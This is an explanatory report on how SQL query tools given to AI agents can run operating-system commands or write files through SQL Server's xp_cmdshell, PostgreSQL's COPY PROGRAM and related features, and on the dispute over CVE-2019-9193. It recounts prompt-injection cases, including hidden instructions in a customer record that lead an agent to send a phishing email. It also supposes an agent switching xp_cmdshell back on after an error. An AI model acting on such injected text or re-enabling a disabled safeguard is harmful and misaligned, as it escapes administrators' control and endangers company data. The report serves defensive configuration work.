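# SQL query tools as paths to operating-system commands and file writes

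## What does it mean to let an agent query a database?

A SQL query tool takes a string of SQL (Structured Query Language, the standard language of relational databases) from an AI model, runs it on a database and returns the result. Companies attach such tools to AI agents so that people can ask about sales, orders or stock in ordinary language. The tools are usually meant only for looking things up, but SQL statements can do more than that. SQL Server's `xp_cmdshell` and PostgreSQL's `COPY ... PROGRAM` run operating-system commands, MySQL's `INTO OUTFILE` writes files, and SQLite's `load_extension` loads native code (compiled machine instructions) into a running program. Whether an agent can only read data or can also run programs therefore depends on how people have set up the tool, the database and the machine it runs on.

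### One question, start to finish

Suppose a sales manager types "What are our sales by region?" into a company's assistant. The assistant is a text-to-SQL agent, an AI system that turns a question in ordinary language into SQL, runs it and answers from the result. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park divides this work into four steps, based on Pandora, a small agent that the security company Trend Micro built as a target for its own attacks.

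First the model classifies the question: what kind of request this is, and which database it concerns. Then it writes the SQL, for which it needs the names of the tables and columns. For the manager's question the result might be:

```
SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM sales GROUP BY region;
```

That line is a statement, a complete instruction in SQL. It adds up the amounts in the sales table for each region. `SUM` is a function, a named piece of code that a statement can call and that returns a value. Databases come with many functions and let users write more. A stored procedure is a similar routine that the database keeps under a name and that a client runs with a dedicated statement (`CALL` in PostgreSQL).

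The query tool now sends the statement to the engine, the database software that parses and executes SQL. The tool connects under a role, a database identity with the privileges an administrator has granted it. The engine checks that this role may read the sales table, computes the sum and returns one row per region. It applies the tool's role no matter who typed the question, so the manager and a new trainee have the same access unless the developer arranges otherwise. This is the only one of the four steps that doesn't involve a model. In the last step, the model reads the rows and writes a sentence or two for the manager.

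Many query tools reach the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI models through this protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the AI application as a host that runs clients, which exchange messages with servers. Despite its name, an MCP server for a database is only a client of that database.

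The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) describes how a model calls a tool. The client asks the server for its list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines its inputs. The model picks a tool, the client sends the call, and the server returns the result. One sample tool, `execute_sql`, takes two strings, a region and a query. A server can use such a schema to reject a call that omits the query or sends a number in its place, but the schema does not restrict what SQL the string contains.

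If a call fails while the tool is running, the server reports the failure as a result, and the specification recommends that the client pass the message to the model so that the model can correct itself and try again. This is useful when the model has misspelled a column name, but it also means that the agent may well respond to a refused statement by writing another.

### Who else can influence the statement

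The manager's request passed through a model before and after the engine ran it, and someone else's text can enter at either stage. Prompt injection is text that reaches a model as data or as a user's request and makes it act against its operator's intent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to how language models work. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the operator's instructions and text it should only read.

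Park demonstrates the problem in both the queries sent to the database and the results it returns. Pandora's prompts instructed the model to keep certain tables from ordinary users, and a direct request for employee records failed. A longer request succeeded by including invented examples in which the user already had access. In the second case, a customer hides instructions in a feedback form or a delivery note. When a service representative later asks the agent for that customer's purchases, the database returns the row containing the hidden text, and the model drafts and sends a phishing email instead of the summary. The representative did nothing unusual and the SQL was harmless, but the attack was possible because the model read the result and also had a tool for sending mail.

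Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older problem in which a web application pastes a visitor's input into a SQL statement and the engine executes part of the input as an instruction. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which they write the statement in advance and send the visitor's input separately, so the engine can never treat the input as an instruction. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have so complete a remedy. A text-to-SQL agent also loses the protection of parameterised queries, at least for the statement as a whole, because the agent writes the statement instead of a developer writing it in advance.

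The route from SQL to the operating system is older than agents. David C recalls that SQL injection could, at its worst, let an attacker run code as the database server. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the model usually carries an attacker's influence into components that trust its output, rather than creating the underlying weakness. Their SQL example comes from earlier work by Pedro and colleagues on a chatbot whose database connection could reach every table and run any type of statement, although the attacker was only a visitor to the website. Prompts that forbade dangerous operations did not reliably stop the attack. The fault in the connection itself does not seem peculiar to AI, since a developer who gave every visitor a SQL prompt with those privileges would have the same problem without any model.

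### Why SQL reaches files and programs

Maintaining a database includes creating accounts, changing settings, importing a million rows from a file, sending a table to another department and adding features that the original software lacked. Database engines let people do much of this work in SQL too, so administrators and analysts use the same language and often the same kind of connection. `SELECT`, which retrieves rows, is one of about 180 SQL commands listed in PostgreSQL's *Reference*.

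| Job | Examples in PostgreSQL |
|---|---|
| Reading data | `SELECT` |
| Changing data | `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `TRUNCATE` |
| Administering the engine | `CREATE ROLE`, `GRANT`, `ALTER SYSTEM` (changes a server setting), `VACUUM` |
| Loading and exporting | `COPY` (moves data between a file and a table) |
| Extending the engine | `CREATE FUNCTION`, `CREATE EXTENSION`, `LOAD` (loads a shared library) |

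Loading, exporting and extending are the jobs that require access to things outside the tables. An engine must open a file to export a table to it, and must load new native code from somewhere before using it. `LOAD` brings a shared library, a file of compiled code, into the server process's memory. Often nobody needs to type the command. According to PostgreSQL's *LOAD*, the engine automatically loads a library of C functions whenever a statement calls one of them. Once an administrator has installed such a function, an ordinary-looking `SELECT` can run native code, and a reader can tell little about what the function does from the first word of the statement.

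Some of the confusion arises because database manuals use "query" more broadly than everyday speech, where it means a question and implies that nothing will change. In PostgreSQL's *COPY*, the placeholder "query" can stand for a `SELECT`, `INSERT`, `UPDATE` or `DELETE`. A developer who offers a tool that "runs queries" may have the everyday meaning in mind while the code accepts all of these statements, or any SQL at all.

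### Three limits on a query

What a SQL statement can do depends on what text the tool lets through, what the database role may do in the database, and what the service account may do on the machine. Different people often set these limits, at different times and for different reasons.

A query first passes through the tool's own code, which a developer can write to forward every string untouched or only strings that pass a check. A SQL validator performs such a check outside the database engine, inspecting each statement before it is passed on. In a stricter design, the model supplies only a value, such as the name of a region, for a statement that the developer has already written. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate their inputs and have proper access controls, but the developer has to work out which SQL is acceptable for a given purpose.

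Then the engine applies the role's privileges. PostgreSQL's *Database Roles* explains that a role can represent a single user or a group, own tables and functions, and pass its privileges on to member roles. To answer the manager, the assistant's role needs only permission to read the sales table. If an administrator grants it nothing else, the engine will refuse a request for the payroll table, even if someone has persuaded the model to make it. A superuser, by contrast, is exempt from the engine's permission checks. The same `COPY` statement naming a file or a program fails under the narrow role and succeeds under the superuser, because PostgreSQL reserves such statements for superusers and members of a few special roles.

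If the engine allows a query to open a file or start a program, the operating system then checks whether the service account, the operating-system account under which the database server process runs, has permission to do so. Crunchy Data's *Database Roles*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, describes database roles as "conceptually completely separate from operating system users". The PostgreSQL developers advise running the server under a separate account that owns the server's data and is not used by any other service. They also advise that this account should not own PostgreSQL's program files, so that an attacker who takes over the server process cannot alter them. Other operating-system controls, such as SELinux on Linux, can stop the server from starting programs even where the role would permit it.

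Running the database server under an account with few privileges limits the damage to the rest of the machine but protects the database much less, so it is a poor substitute for limiting the role's permissions. The server has to read and write its own data files, and a program running under the same account can normally reach those files too. That gives it access to every table on the server, including tables the role had no permission to read.

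### What a tool's description settles

A tool's description does not impose any of the three limits. A description such as "Runs read-only queries on the sales database" helps the model choose the right tool, but it does not change the tool's code, the role's privileges or the service account's permissions.

MCP servers can also describe a tool more formally by attaching labels called annotations. The `readOnlyHint` annotation marks a tool as one that does not modify its environment. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) write in a blog post about these labels, "They aren't enforcement." A server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# programmers, gives the same warning and applies it even to a tool's title.

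The maintainers are mainly concerned with dishonest labels, but an honest mistake has the same result. A developer who believes that queries only read data will label a query tool read-only in good faith. The mistake matters because client programs act on these labels. If a tool has no label, the protocol's default is to assume that it can change and destroy things. But if a server that the client trusts labels a tool read-only, the client may skip asking a person to approve the call. A wrong label can therefore be worse than none, because it can remove the only chance for a person to read the SQL before it runs.

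The Model Context Protocol maintainers tell developers to rely on "deterministic controls" for actual safety guarantees, meaning mechanisms that behave the same way whatever the model has read. David C, writing about prompt injection, reaches the same view and suggests judging a design by assuming that, in the worst case, an attacker has direct access to the tool. For a query tool, that means imagining a hostile person typing SQL straight into it. The model's good behavior then offers no protection, and only the tool's code, the role and the service account limit what the attacker can do.

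### Where the effect lands

Most SQL engines, including PostgreSQL, run as a server, which is a separate process, often on a separate machine, that receives requests from other programs over a connection. If a statement makes such an engine write a file or start a program, this happens on the database machine, and there may be no trace of it on the agent's own machine. This gives the agent some protection, though the database machine may well be the more valuable of the two. When a developer runs the agent and the database server on one laptop, they are separated only by their operating-system accounts, or not at all if they share one.

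Unlike PostgreSQL, SQLite is an embedded engine, a library that runs inside the application's own process and reads and writes the database file directly. Its developers call it "serverless" in the older sense, meaning that it has no separate server process. The cloud databases now sold as serverless do run on servers, which the provider manages, so this report groups them with PostgreSQL.

SQLite, an embedded engine, runs inside the agent's process and has no roles. Its developers left out `GRANT` and `REVOKE`, the commands that give and withdraw privileges, because they considered them meaningless in an embedded engine. The only access permissions that apply to an SQLite database are those the operating system applies to an ordinary file. The engine runs under the agent's account rather than a separate service account, so a statement that writes a file does so with the agent's permissions.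 Native code that a statement loads shares the agent's memory, including any passwords or keys for other services that the agent holds there.

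## How does SQL Server run operating-system commands?

SQL Server, Microsoft's database engine, includes a procedure called `xp_cmdshell` that passes a string, such as `dir`, to the Windows command shell to run. It is an extended stored procedure, which means that its definition is in SQL Server but its compiled code is in a file outside the database. A client calls it with `EXECUTE`, like any other stored procedure, over the same connection it uses for a `SELECT`. A query tool that forwards every string to the engine will also forward these calls.

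### From a string to a Windows process

Microsoft's *xp_cmdshell (Transact-SQL)*, the manual page for the procedure, gives an example that lists the executable files in the current directory:

```
EXECUTE xp_cmdshell 'dir *.exe';
```

The part in quotation marks is a Windows command, not SQL. The engine treats it as text of up to 8,000 characters, starts a Windows process and passes the text to it. The caller gets no answer until the command finishes, so a command that hangs also holds up the caller. The engine then returns the output as rows in a single text column, along with a code of 0 for success or 1 for failure. If the caller adds the option `NO_OUTPUT`, the engine returns only a message that the command has completed.

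The command's output comes back as rows, so a query tool needs no extra feature to return it. The model receives a list of files in the same form as a list of sales by region and can use it to write the next statement.

Other examples on the manual page write text to a file and copy a database backup to a shared folder on a second server. The copying example shows that a process started on the database machine can also do damage elsewhere on the network if its Windows account has rights there.

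### Whose rights the process has

In SQL Server, a tool connects under a server-level identity called a login, and "role" mostly means a group of logins or users. The most powerful role is sysadmin. The `CONTROL SERVER` permission gives a login much the same power without membership in sysadmin. The Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2024) treats the two as equivalent in its benchmark, or security checklist, for SQL Server 2022.

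When a member of sysadmin calls `xp_cmdshell`, the process it starts has the same rights as the SQL Server service account. Microsoft acknowledges that this account often has more permissions than the command needs. What a sysadmin's command can do to the machine therefore depends on the service account chosen when the server was installed, possibly years before anyone considered connecting an agent. CIS recommends against making the service account a Windows administrator.

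Anyone outside sysadmin gets a different Windows account, the proxy account. An administrator sets it up in three steps:

1. Create a Windows account with only the permissions that the commands require.
2. Store its name and password in SQL Server with a procedure called `sp_xp_cmdshell_proxy_account`.
3. Grant particular users permission to execute `xp_cmdshell`.

When a caller outside sysadmin runs `xp_cmdshell`, the call fails if no proxy account exists. If one exists, all such callers share it, because SQL Server looks for a single credential with a fixed name. An administrator who grants an agent access to `xp_cmdshell` so that it can list one folder may also give it any rights the proxy was granted for an older application.

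The proxy account does not restrict a sysadmin, whose commands still run under the service account. A developer could configure a low-privilege proxy, test it with an ordinary login, and then connect the agent as a sysadmin, in which case SQL Server would not use the proxy. Microsoft suggests checking the account by having `xp_cmdshell` run `whoami.exe`, a Windows program that prints the name of the account it is running under.

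### Off by default since 2005

MSSQLTips' *Get started with SQL Server xp_cmdshell* traces the xp_cmdshell procedure back at least to SQL Server 6.5, a 1990s release. According to Microsoft's *xp_cmdshell Option*, the setting that controls the procedure arrived with SQL Server 2005. It applies to the whole server and is off on new installations.

Microsoft now advises developers not to use `xp_cmdshell` in new code and advises administrators to generally leave it off. It makes an exception for older applications that depend on the procedure and can't be rewritten, but recommends turning it on only for as long as the task takes. A text-to-SQL agent is almost always new code, so it is unlikely to qualify for the exception. But the agent may well connect to a server that also hosts an older application, and the setting an administrator chose for that application also applies to the agent's connection.

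### The dispute over switching it off

Security checklists have long required administrators to keep the option off. Tenable's *2.15 Ensure 'xp_cmdshell' Server Configuration Option is set to '0'* reproduces an older version of the CIS requirement, along with its rationale that attackers commonly use the procedure to read or write data on a database server's operating system.

The US Defense Department has a similar rule in its configuration guide for SQL Server 2022. STIG Viewer's *Access to xp_cmdshell must be disabled unless specifically required and approved* (2025) says the procedure runs programs "outside the controls of database access permissions". SQL Server can control who starts a command, but its table permissions don't restrict what the command does afterwards. The rule allows approved use. An auditor checks whether the option is on and, if it is, looks for an approval in the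 system's documentation. A missing approval is a medium-severity finding.

Many database administrators think that the rule achieves very little. Brian Kelley, a SQL Server specialist and certified auditor, makes this case in an article for MSSQLTips. By default, only logins with `CONTROL SERVER` can run `xp_cmdshell`, and sysadmins have that permission automatically. The same logins can turn the option back on. Administrators can add triggers or policies to stop them, but a sysadmin can remove those. Some of Microsoft's own components switch the option on if it is off, run their command and switch it off again. Kelley concludes that disabling the procedure is not an effective security control, although it is still sensible to leave it off where nobody needs it.

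Iannucci (2024), in *xp_cmdshell in SQL Server*, reaches the same conclusion from experience as a consultant. Iannucci quotes a report of a ransomware infection that began when a SQL Server process launched a Windows shell, and agrees that this is dangerous, but calls it "irrelevant" whether `xp_cmdshell` is enabled. Iannucci thinks administrators should instead find out who has `CONTROL SERVER` or belongs to sysadmin, and whether those people need that access.

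CIS has partly dropped the requirement. The change history in its SQL Server 2019 benchmark (CIS, 2023) lists the "deprecation" of the `xp_cmdshell` check under September 2020, without a reason. The SQL Server 2017 benchmark (CIS, 2021) kept the check, so an auditor using both could fail one server and pass another with the same setting. The March 2024 version of the SQL Server 2022 benchmark, which lists Kelley as an editor, has no such check. It adds a recommendation to limit sysadmin membership, which is where Kelley and Iannucci think the effort should go.

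CIS has not fully accepted this argument. In its benchmarks for SQL Server 2019 and 2022, it still tells administrators to switch off several other features, including Database Mail and the OLE Automation procedures, which let SQL call other Windows components, even though a sysadmin can switch these back on just as easily.

### What the setting does for an agent

Kelley and Iannucci both write about human administrators, and some of their reasoning changes when the login belongs to an agent. They also simplify the permissions a little. Iannucci writes that only holders of `CONTROL SERVER` can use the procedure, but an administrator can grant it to ordinary users through the proxy arrangement. Some logins without `CONTROL SERVER` can also change the option. Microsoft's *sp_invoke_external_rest_endpoint (Transact-SQL)*, a manual page for a newer feature, explains that changing any server setting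 of this kind requires the `ALTER SETTINGS` permission, which members of a lesser group, serveradmin, also have. Together, these rules give four cases.

| The agent's login | Option off | Option on |
|---|---|---|
| Member of sysadmin | Can switch the option on, then run commands as the service account | Can run commands as the service account |
| Member of serveradmin only | Can switch the option on but not run commands | Cannot run commands |
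| Ordinary login with permission to execute `xp_cmdshell` | Cannot run commands | Can run commands as the proxy account, if one exists |
| Ordinary login without that permission | Cannot run commands | Cannot run commands |

The practitioners are right that disabling `xp_cmdshell` does not stop an agent with a sysadmin login. The agent can enable the option and then run the command, unless the query tool's own code refuses the statement that changes the setting. An agent might do this even when no one is attacking it. Suppose a user asks it to import a file, and the model tries `xp_cmdshell` to find the file's name. The engine returns an error saying the option is disabled, and the model could respond by enabling it.

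Still, leaving the option off has some value. It stops a model that tries the procedure once and gives up, and it adds a step that administrators can watch for. Splunk's *Detection*, a ready-made rule for the company's monitoring software, looks for changes to the option in the Windows event log, under event number 15457. The rule is off by default, and it sends an alert only after the change has been made. Some Microsoft components also change the option during normal operation, so harmless changes can trigger alerts too.

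The larger difference is trust. Kelley reasons that people with this level of rights "should be considered trusted", so it makes more sense to monitor them than to try to block them. PostgreSQL's developers similarly believe that superusers have no boundary left to cross. This reasoning doesn't fit an agent, because even if an administrator trusts the company that made the model and the colleague who is typing, a customer's delivery note can still enter the model's context and influence the SQL. Kelley's argument is therefore a good reason to keep an agent out of sysadmin, but it does little to justify relaxing about `xp_cmdshell`.

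An agent using an ordinary login without permission to execute the procedure cannot run commands whether the option is on or off, and it cannot change the setting. Leaving the option off then protects mainly against later mistakes, such as an administrator granting the permission to a group without remembering that the agent belongs to it.

The checklists' case is strongest for an ordinary login that has permission to run commands. The agent can then run commands as the proxy account only while the option is on, and it can't turn the option on itself, so the practitioners' objection doesn't apply. This arrangement is probably uncommon, because somebody has to set it up deliberately, but an agent that takes over an older application's login could inherit it.

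All of this depends on knowing which case the agent is in, which a list of sysadmin's members does not always show. A login may hold `CONTROL SERVER` without being a member. CIS also warns that an account with the `db_owner` role in `msdb`, a system database that SQL Server uses for scheduled jobs, can make itself a sysadmin. If an administrator has made a local Windows group into a SQL Server login, anyone with administrator rights on the machine can add an account to the group and so give it the group's database rights. CIS recommends against such logins for this reason.

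### SQL Server's other routes

Turning off `xp_cmdshell` leaves several other ways to run code from SQL Server. The closest substitute is SQL Server Agent, which is unrelated to AI agents. It is a scheduler that many companies use for backups and maintenance. According to Microsoft's *Manage job steps*, the steps in a scheduled job can run Windows commands and PowerShell scripts, among other things. Microsoft's *Create a CmdExec Job Step* says that only sysadmins can create a command step by default. Other users need access to a proxy account, which is separate from the one for `xp_cmdshell`. The scheduler must also be running. SQL Server Agent doesn't return a command step's output directly to the caller as rows, but it can write the output to a table for a later query to read.

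CLR assemblies are libraries of compiled .NET code that SQL Server can run if the `clr enabled` setting, which is off by default, is turned on. Developers used to rely on the `SAFE` label to keep an assembly from accessing files and the network. Microsoft's *clr enabled (server configuration option)* now warns that even an assembly with this label may be able to access outside resources and acquire sysadmin privileges. Since SQL Server 2017, the `clr strict security` setting has by default made the engine treat every assembly as unsafe, whatever its label. Microsoft recommends that administrators sign their assemblies and advises against turning off `clr strict security`.

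SQL Server can also run scripts in Python, R and other languages through `sp_execute_external_script`. Microsoft's *external scripts enabled server configuration option* lists the setting as off by default, but the installer for Machine Learning Services, the component that provides Python and R, can turn it on. An administrator who installed that component for a team of analysts may not think of it as a way for a query tool to run code.

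SQL Server 2025 added `sp_invoke_external_rest_endpoint`, a procedure that sends a request to a web address and returns the reply. Microsoft cautions that it can transfer data to an outside party, and a single request can carry up to 100 megabytes. The procedure doesn't run commands on the database machine. It is off by default in SQL Server 2025 and on by default in Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's cloud service. The cloud service accepts only addresses on a list of Microsoft domains, but a company's own SQL Server doesn't have this restriction.

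Once the feature is on, a user needs the database permission `EXECUTE ANY EXTERNAL ENDPOINT`, which an administrator can grant to an account that can otherwise only read data. An agent with that permission could send the sales table outside the company without belonging to sysadmin, changing a row or starting a Windows process.

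## How does PostgreSQL run programs from a query?

PostgreSQL runs operating-system commands through `COPY`, a statement that people mostly use to load a file into a table or save a table to a file. SQL Server has an option to turn off `xp_cmdshell`, but PostgreSQL has no equivalent for this feature, so an administrator cannot turn it off for the whole server. Whether a query tool can start a program depends mainly on the role it connects as. In late 2025 two developers proposed ways to disable the feature, but neither proposal succeeded.

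### Where COPY sends and finds its data

`COPY TO` takes rows out of a table, and `COPY FROM` adds rows to one. The other end of the transfer can be the client's connection, a file or a program. The manual from PostgreSQL has an example of each, all using a table of countries:

```
COPY country TO STDOUT (DELIMITER '|');
COPY country FROM '/usr1/proj/bray/sql/country_data';
COPY country TO PROGRAM 'gzip > /usr1/proj/bray/sql/country_data.gz';
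```

With `STDOUT`, the engine sends the rows back over the connection that carried the statement, here with a vertical bar between columns. It doesn't open a file, and any role that can read the table can use this form. With `STDIN`, the engine receives rows over the connection, also without opening a file.

When the statement gives a path, the server opens that file itself, under the service account. An analyst whose file is on a laptop will therefore get an error, or possibly a different file with the same name on the database machine.

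`PROGRAM` makes the server run a command. In the example, the engine starts a shell, and the shell starts `gzip`, a compression program. The engine writes the rows to `gzip`'s standard input, the stream from which a program reads by default. The `>` sign makes the shell save the compressed output in a file. When `COPY FROM` is used with a program, the engine instead reads the command's output and adds each line to the table as a row. A company could use this to load a compressed file without unpacking it first.

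In either direction, the caller receives only a count of the rows copied. SQL Server returns a command's output immediately as rows, whereas PostgreSQL's `COPY FROM` puts the output in a table, which the caller needs another statement to read. This is a small obstacle for an agent, which normally sends several statements during a task. `COPY TO` doesn't change the table, so a tool that tries to block only changes to data may let it through.

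PostgreSQL's developers warn that the shell will interpret any special characters in the command. They recommend a fixed command string, or at least one that contains no user input. A developer can follow this advice when writing a nightly export job, but a text-to-SQL agent writes the whole statement, including the command.

### The roles that permit it

Only superusers and members of three predefined roles can name a file or a program in `COPY`. `pg_read_server_files` lets its members read files on the database machine, `pg_write_server_files` lets them write files there, and `pg_execute_server_program` lets them run programs.

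| The tool's role | `COPY` over the connection | `COPY` with a server file | `COPY` with a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Yes | No | No |
| `pg_read_server_files` | Yes | Read only | No |
| `pg_write_server_files` | Yes | Write only | No |
| `pg_execute_server_program` | Yes | No | Yes |
| Superuser | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Roles other than superusers also need the usual table privileges: `SELECT` to copy rows out and `INSERT` to copy them in. Any limits on which rows a role can see also apply when it copies the table out. A role with none of the three memberships can still query and export everything it is allowed to read.

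Two of these roles allow more than their names suggest. A member of `pg_execute_server_program` can read and write files through programs without belonging to either file role. For a `PROGRAM` statement, such as the `gzip` example, the engine checks only for `pg_execute_server_program` because the shell writes the file. `pg_write_server_files` doesn't permit `PROGRAM`, but it lets a member write any file that the service account can. Those files usually include the server's own data and configuration, so an administrator should treat this role as close to superuser.

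PostgreSQL also has no equivalent of SQL Server's proxy account. A program that `COPY` starts always runs as the service account, whether the caller is a superuser or an otherwise ordinary role with permission to run programs.

Nobody belongs to these roles until an administrator grants membership. The manual used to call them "default roles", and in a 2019 mailing-list discussion Jeff Janes objected that readers could take this to mean that everyone has them by default.

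### The client's own copy command

People often confuse `COPY` with `\copy`, a command in PostgreSQL's command-line client, psql. When someone runs `\copy`, psql sends the server a `COPY` statement with `STDIN` or `STDOUT` and reads or writes the file itself. The file is on the client's machine, and access depends on the operating-system account running psql. `\copy` can also run a program on the client's machine, and it needs none of the three predefined roles.

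Most query tools send SQL to the engine through a programming library, and the engine rejects `\copy` as a syntax error. A tool that passes the model's text to psql is much more exposed, because psql carries out its own commands, such as `\copy`, before anything reaches the engine. The agent could therefore read files and start programs on the machine where the tool runs, and no database setting would prevent it.

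psql has also confused data with instructions. According to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026), a scripted `COPY ... FROM STDIN` could fail at the start, for instance because the table didn't exist, and psql would then read the data lines that followed as SQL commands. If those lines held text from customers, part of it could run as a statement. The developers fixed this in August 2026.

### The dispute over CVE-2019-9193

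In a March 2019 blog post, the security company Trustwave presented `COPY ... PROGRAM` as a vulnerability, CVE-2019-9193. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public catalogue of security flaws, and many companies use software that scans their systems for anything listed in it. According to the entry, which Red Hat's *CVE-2019-9193* reproduces, the feature is on by default in PostgreSQL 9.3 to 11.2 and lets superusers and members of `pg_execute_server_program` run arbitrary code as the database's operating-system user.

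PostgreSQL's developers agreed that the feature works this way but denied that it is a flaw. Verite (2019), in *CVE-2019-9193 about COPY FROM/TO PROGRAM*, brought the post to the project's mailing list and called the claim groundless because an attacker would already have to be a superuser. Tom Lane, one of PostgreSQL's main developers, replied that the claim assumed a security boundary between superusers and the server's operating-system account, and that no such boundary exists.

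Lane's evidence was that PostgreSQL supports "untrusted" versions of procedural languages such as Python and Perl, in which a superuser can write database functions that do anything the service account can do. The developers would be unlikely to offer this feature if they were trying to confine superusers to the database. Removing `COPY ... PROGRAM` would not reduce a superuser's power over the machine.

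In its official statement, *CVE-2019-9193* (2019), the PostgreSQL project said it believed the entry "was filed in error". It added that the server refuses to run as root, the all-powerful account on Unix systems, because a database superuser can act as the server's account. It also corrected the entry by saying that the two file roles mentioned there do not permit `COPY ... PROGRAM`. Its advice was to "never grant superuser access to remote or otherwise untrusted users".

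The Trustwave post had compared the feature with SQL Server's `xp_cmdshell`. Andres Freund, another PostgreSQL developer, pointed out that a privileged SQL Server account can turn that procedure on from SQL. Jeremy Schneider of Amazon Web Services recalled that Oracle database administrators can also run programs through the database's scheduler. Magnus Hagander, also a PostgreSQL developer, reported that the post's author had more or less conceded that the feature was not a vulnerability but still disagreed with its design.

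The project disputed the entry, but it remains in the catalogue with a note about the disagreement. Organisations that rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10 have reached very different results:

- Red Hat agrees with the project and gives it 0.
- The US government's National Vulnerability Database gives it 7.2, on the assumption that an attacker needs high privileges.
- Sonatype, a company that checks software components, gave it 9.8 in a report that Rajwade (2019), in *BUG #15731*, sent to PostgreSQL with a request for a fix. That score assumes that an attacker needs no privileges at all.

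The Sonatype score is wrong for the feature as PostgreSQL ships it. It would be about right for a public chatbot that passes SQL to a superuser connection, because any visitor could reach the feature without a database account. Hagander allowed for something like this in replying to Rajwade that the product was behaving as intended, though "it may be misconfigured in some deployments".

The version range in the entry has caused confusion because it suggests that releases after 11.2 are safe. In November 2023 a user wrote that version 13.7 was also vulnerable. Lane replied that the entry was "erroneous in full", so a mistake about versions was no surprise. The feature works the same way in later releases because the developers never considered it something to fix.

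### Proposals to disable the feature

The developers' position left administrators unable to remove the feature from a superuser, though some wanted to. Krosing (2022) had already proposed an optional ban on local file access in *Hardening PostgreSQL via (optional) ban on local file system access*, because the three predefined roles do not stop an attacker who has become a superuser.

Chavez (2025), in *Support a `--with-copy-program` compile flag*, asked for an option to build PostgreSQL without `COPY ... PROGRAM`. Chavez works at Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases. Heikki Linnakangas replied that there is no security boundary between superusers and the shell, because superusers have many other ways to reach it, and Freund said there were dozens. Nathan Bossart thought many people would like such a boundary but knew of no serious work on one. The discussion, held that November, ended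 after four messages without any code.

Three weeks later, Remizov (2025) submitted working code for a server setting that would be on by default, in *[PATCH] Add enable_copy_program GUC to control COPY PROGRAM*. An administrator could turn it off by editing the configuration file and restarting the server, and `COPY ... PROGRAM` would then fail even for superusers. SQL commands that change settings could not turn it back on.

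Remizov had seen an attacker get into an exposed server through a weak or default superuser password. Remizov argued that `COPY ... PROGRAM` was the obvious next step for such an attacker because it takes one statement and needs no extra software. Automated malware often targets it for the same reason, and an attacker whose usual method fails may give up. Remizov also said that security scanners still flag the disputed CVE entry as serious, and that some companies' rules require administrators to disable high-risk features. The proposal listed several other routes to the operating system and described the setting as "a mitigating control, not a security boundary".

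The replies were mostly hostile. Ashutosh Bapat asked why anyone needed the setting, since ordinary roles already can't use the feature unless an administrator grants them access. Lane called the argument "nonsense" because a superuser could change the setting back, and thought that extra complication was bad for security. Euler Taveira wrote that also blocking the other routes would mean forbidding some very popular features, including ordinary exports to files.

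Remizov answered Lane that changing the setting would require restarting the server, which an attacker with only a database connection could not do. Kirill Reshke then showed that a superuser can use SQL to overwrite the configuration file and crash the server, which may then restart with the new configuration. Remizov withdrew the proposal the same day, writing that the setting "buys less than I'd hoped".

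The discussion continued for two more days without it. Jelte Fennema-Nio argued that almost no users need superusers to be able to run shell commands so easily, and that attackers benefit most. Fennema-Nio suggested blocking the simplest routes by default, adding a setting to restore them, and documenting that harder routes remain. Lane thought it "folly" to claim that any such setting would be bulletproof, though Fennema-Nio had not claimed that. They disagreed about whether it is worth making an attack harder without making it impossible.

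Lane did support one change. Jacob Champion had suggested that a new installation should give its owner a role that can manage almost everything inside the database but cannot reach outside it. Getting superuser access would require some step on the machine itself. Lane liked the idea of such a step and compared it with Unix systems that don't allow anyone to log in as root. The change would reduce the number of superuser connections rather than restrict what those connections can do.

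On November 19, 2026, PostgreSQL (2026) announced version 19, which contains neither the compile flag nor the setting. The changes to `COPY` in the release notes are mostly conveniences, such as JSON output. One could help administrators a little, because the server now reports when a session is waiting for `COPY` to read from or write to a file or program, and monitoring software can detect this. The three predefined roles still control access.

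### An agent connected as superuser

Linnakangas and Lane have the stronger argument when an agent connects as a superuser. Someone who controls the agent's SQL can use any route available to a human superuser, so closing one would not confine the agent to the database.

Remizov's best point is also weaker here. It assumes that attackers run a fixed script and give up when it fails, but an agent can respond to an error by trying another statement. A capable model probably knows many of the alternatives that the developers listed, and the error message in Remizov's code included a hint naming the setting to change. Blocking `COPY ... PROGRAM` might still stop an attack that uses instructions hidden in a customer record, but only if those instructions are limited to that statement and the model doesn't look for another way to comply.

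A switch would be more useful against accidents. If a manager asks the agent for a compressed copy of the sales table, the agent could reasonably follow the manual's `gzip` example and run a shell command on the database machine, although nobody intended it to have that ability. With the feature off, it might export the rows over the connection and compress them elsewhere. The benefit is modest, and an administrator can get it more reliably by giving the agent a different role.

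The project's advice already covers this case, because an agent that reads text from customers counts as an untrusted user under the 2019 statement.

### An agent with an ordinary role

Linnakangas's reply is about superusers, so it does not show that every PostgreSQL connection leads to a shell. An ordinary role cannot write functions in the untrusted languages, load arbitrary libraries or change the server's configuration file. Bapat's question is the relevant one for an agent using an ordinary role, because the feature is already off for that agent if nobody has granted it `pg_execute_server_program`.

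The administrator has to check that this is true. The agent's role may inherit one of the three memberships through a group, perhaps because the group once ran nightly imports. A superuser may also have written a function that runs with its owner's privileges, and an ordinary role that is allowed to call the function can do whatever its code permits. If the agent belongs to `pg_execute_server_program`, the administrator should think of it as a superuser, because it can run programs as the account that owns the database's files. The 2019 statement treats the two kinds of role alike for this purpose.

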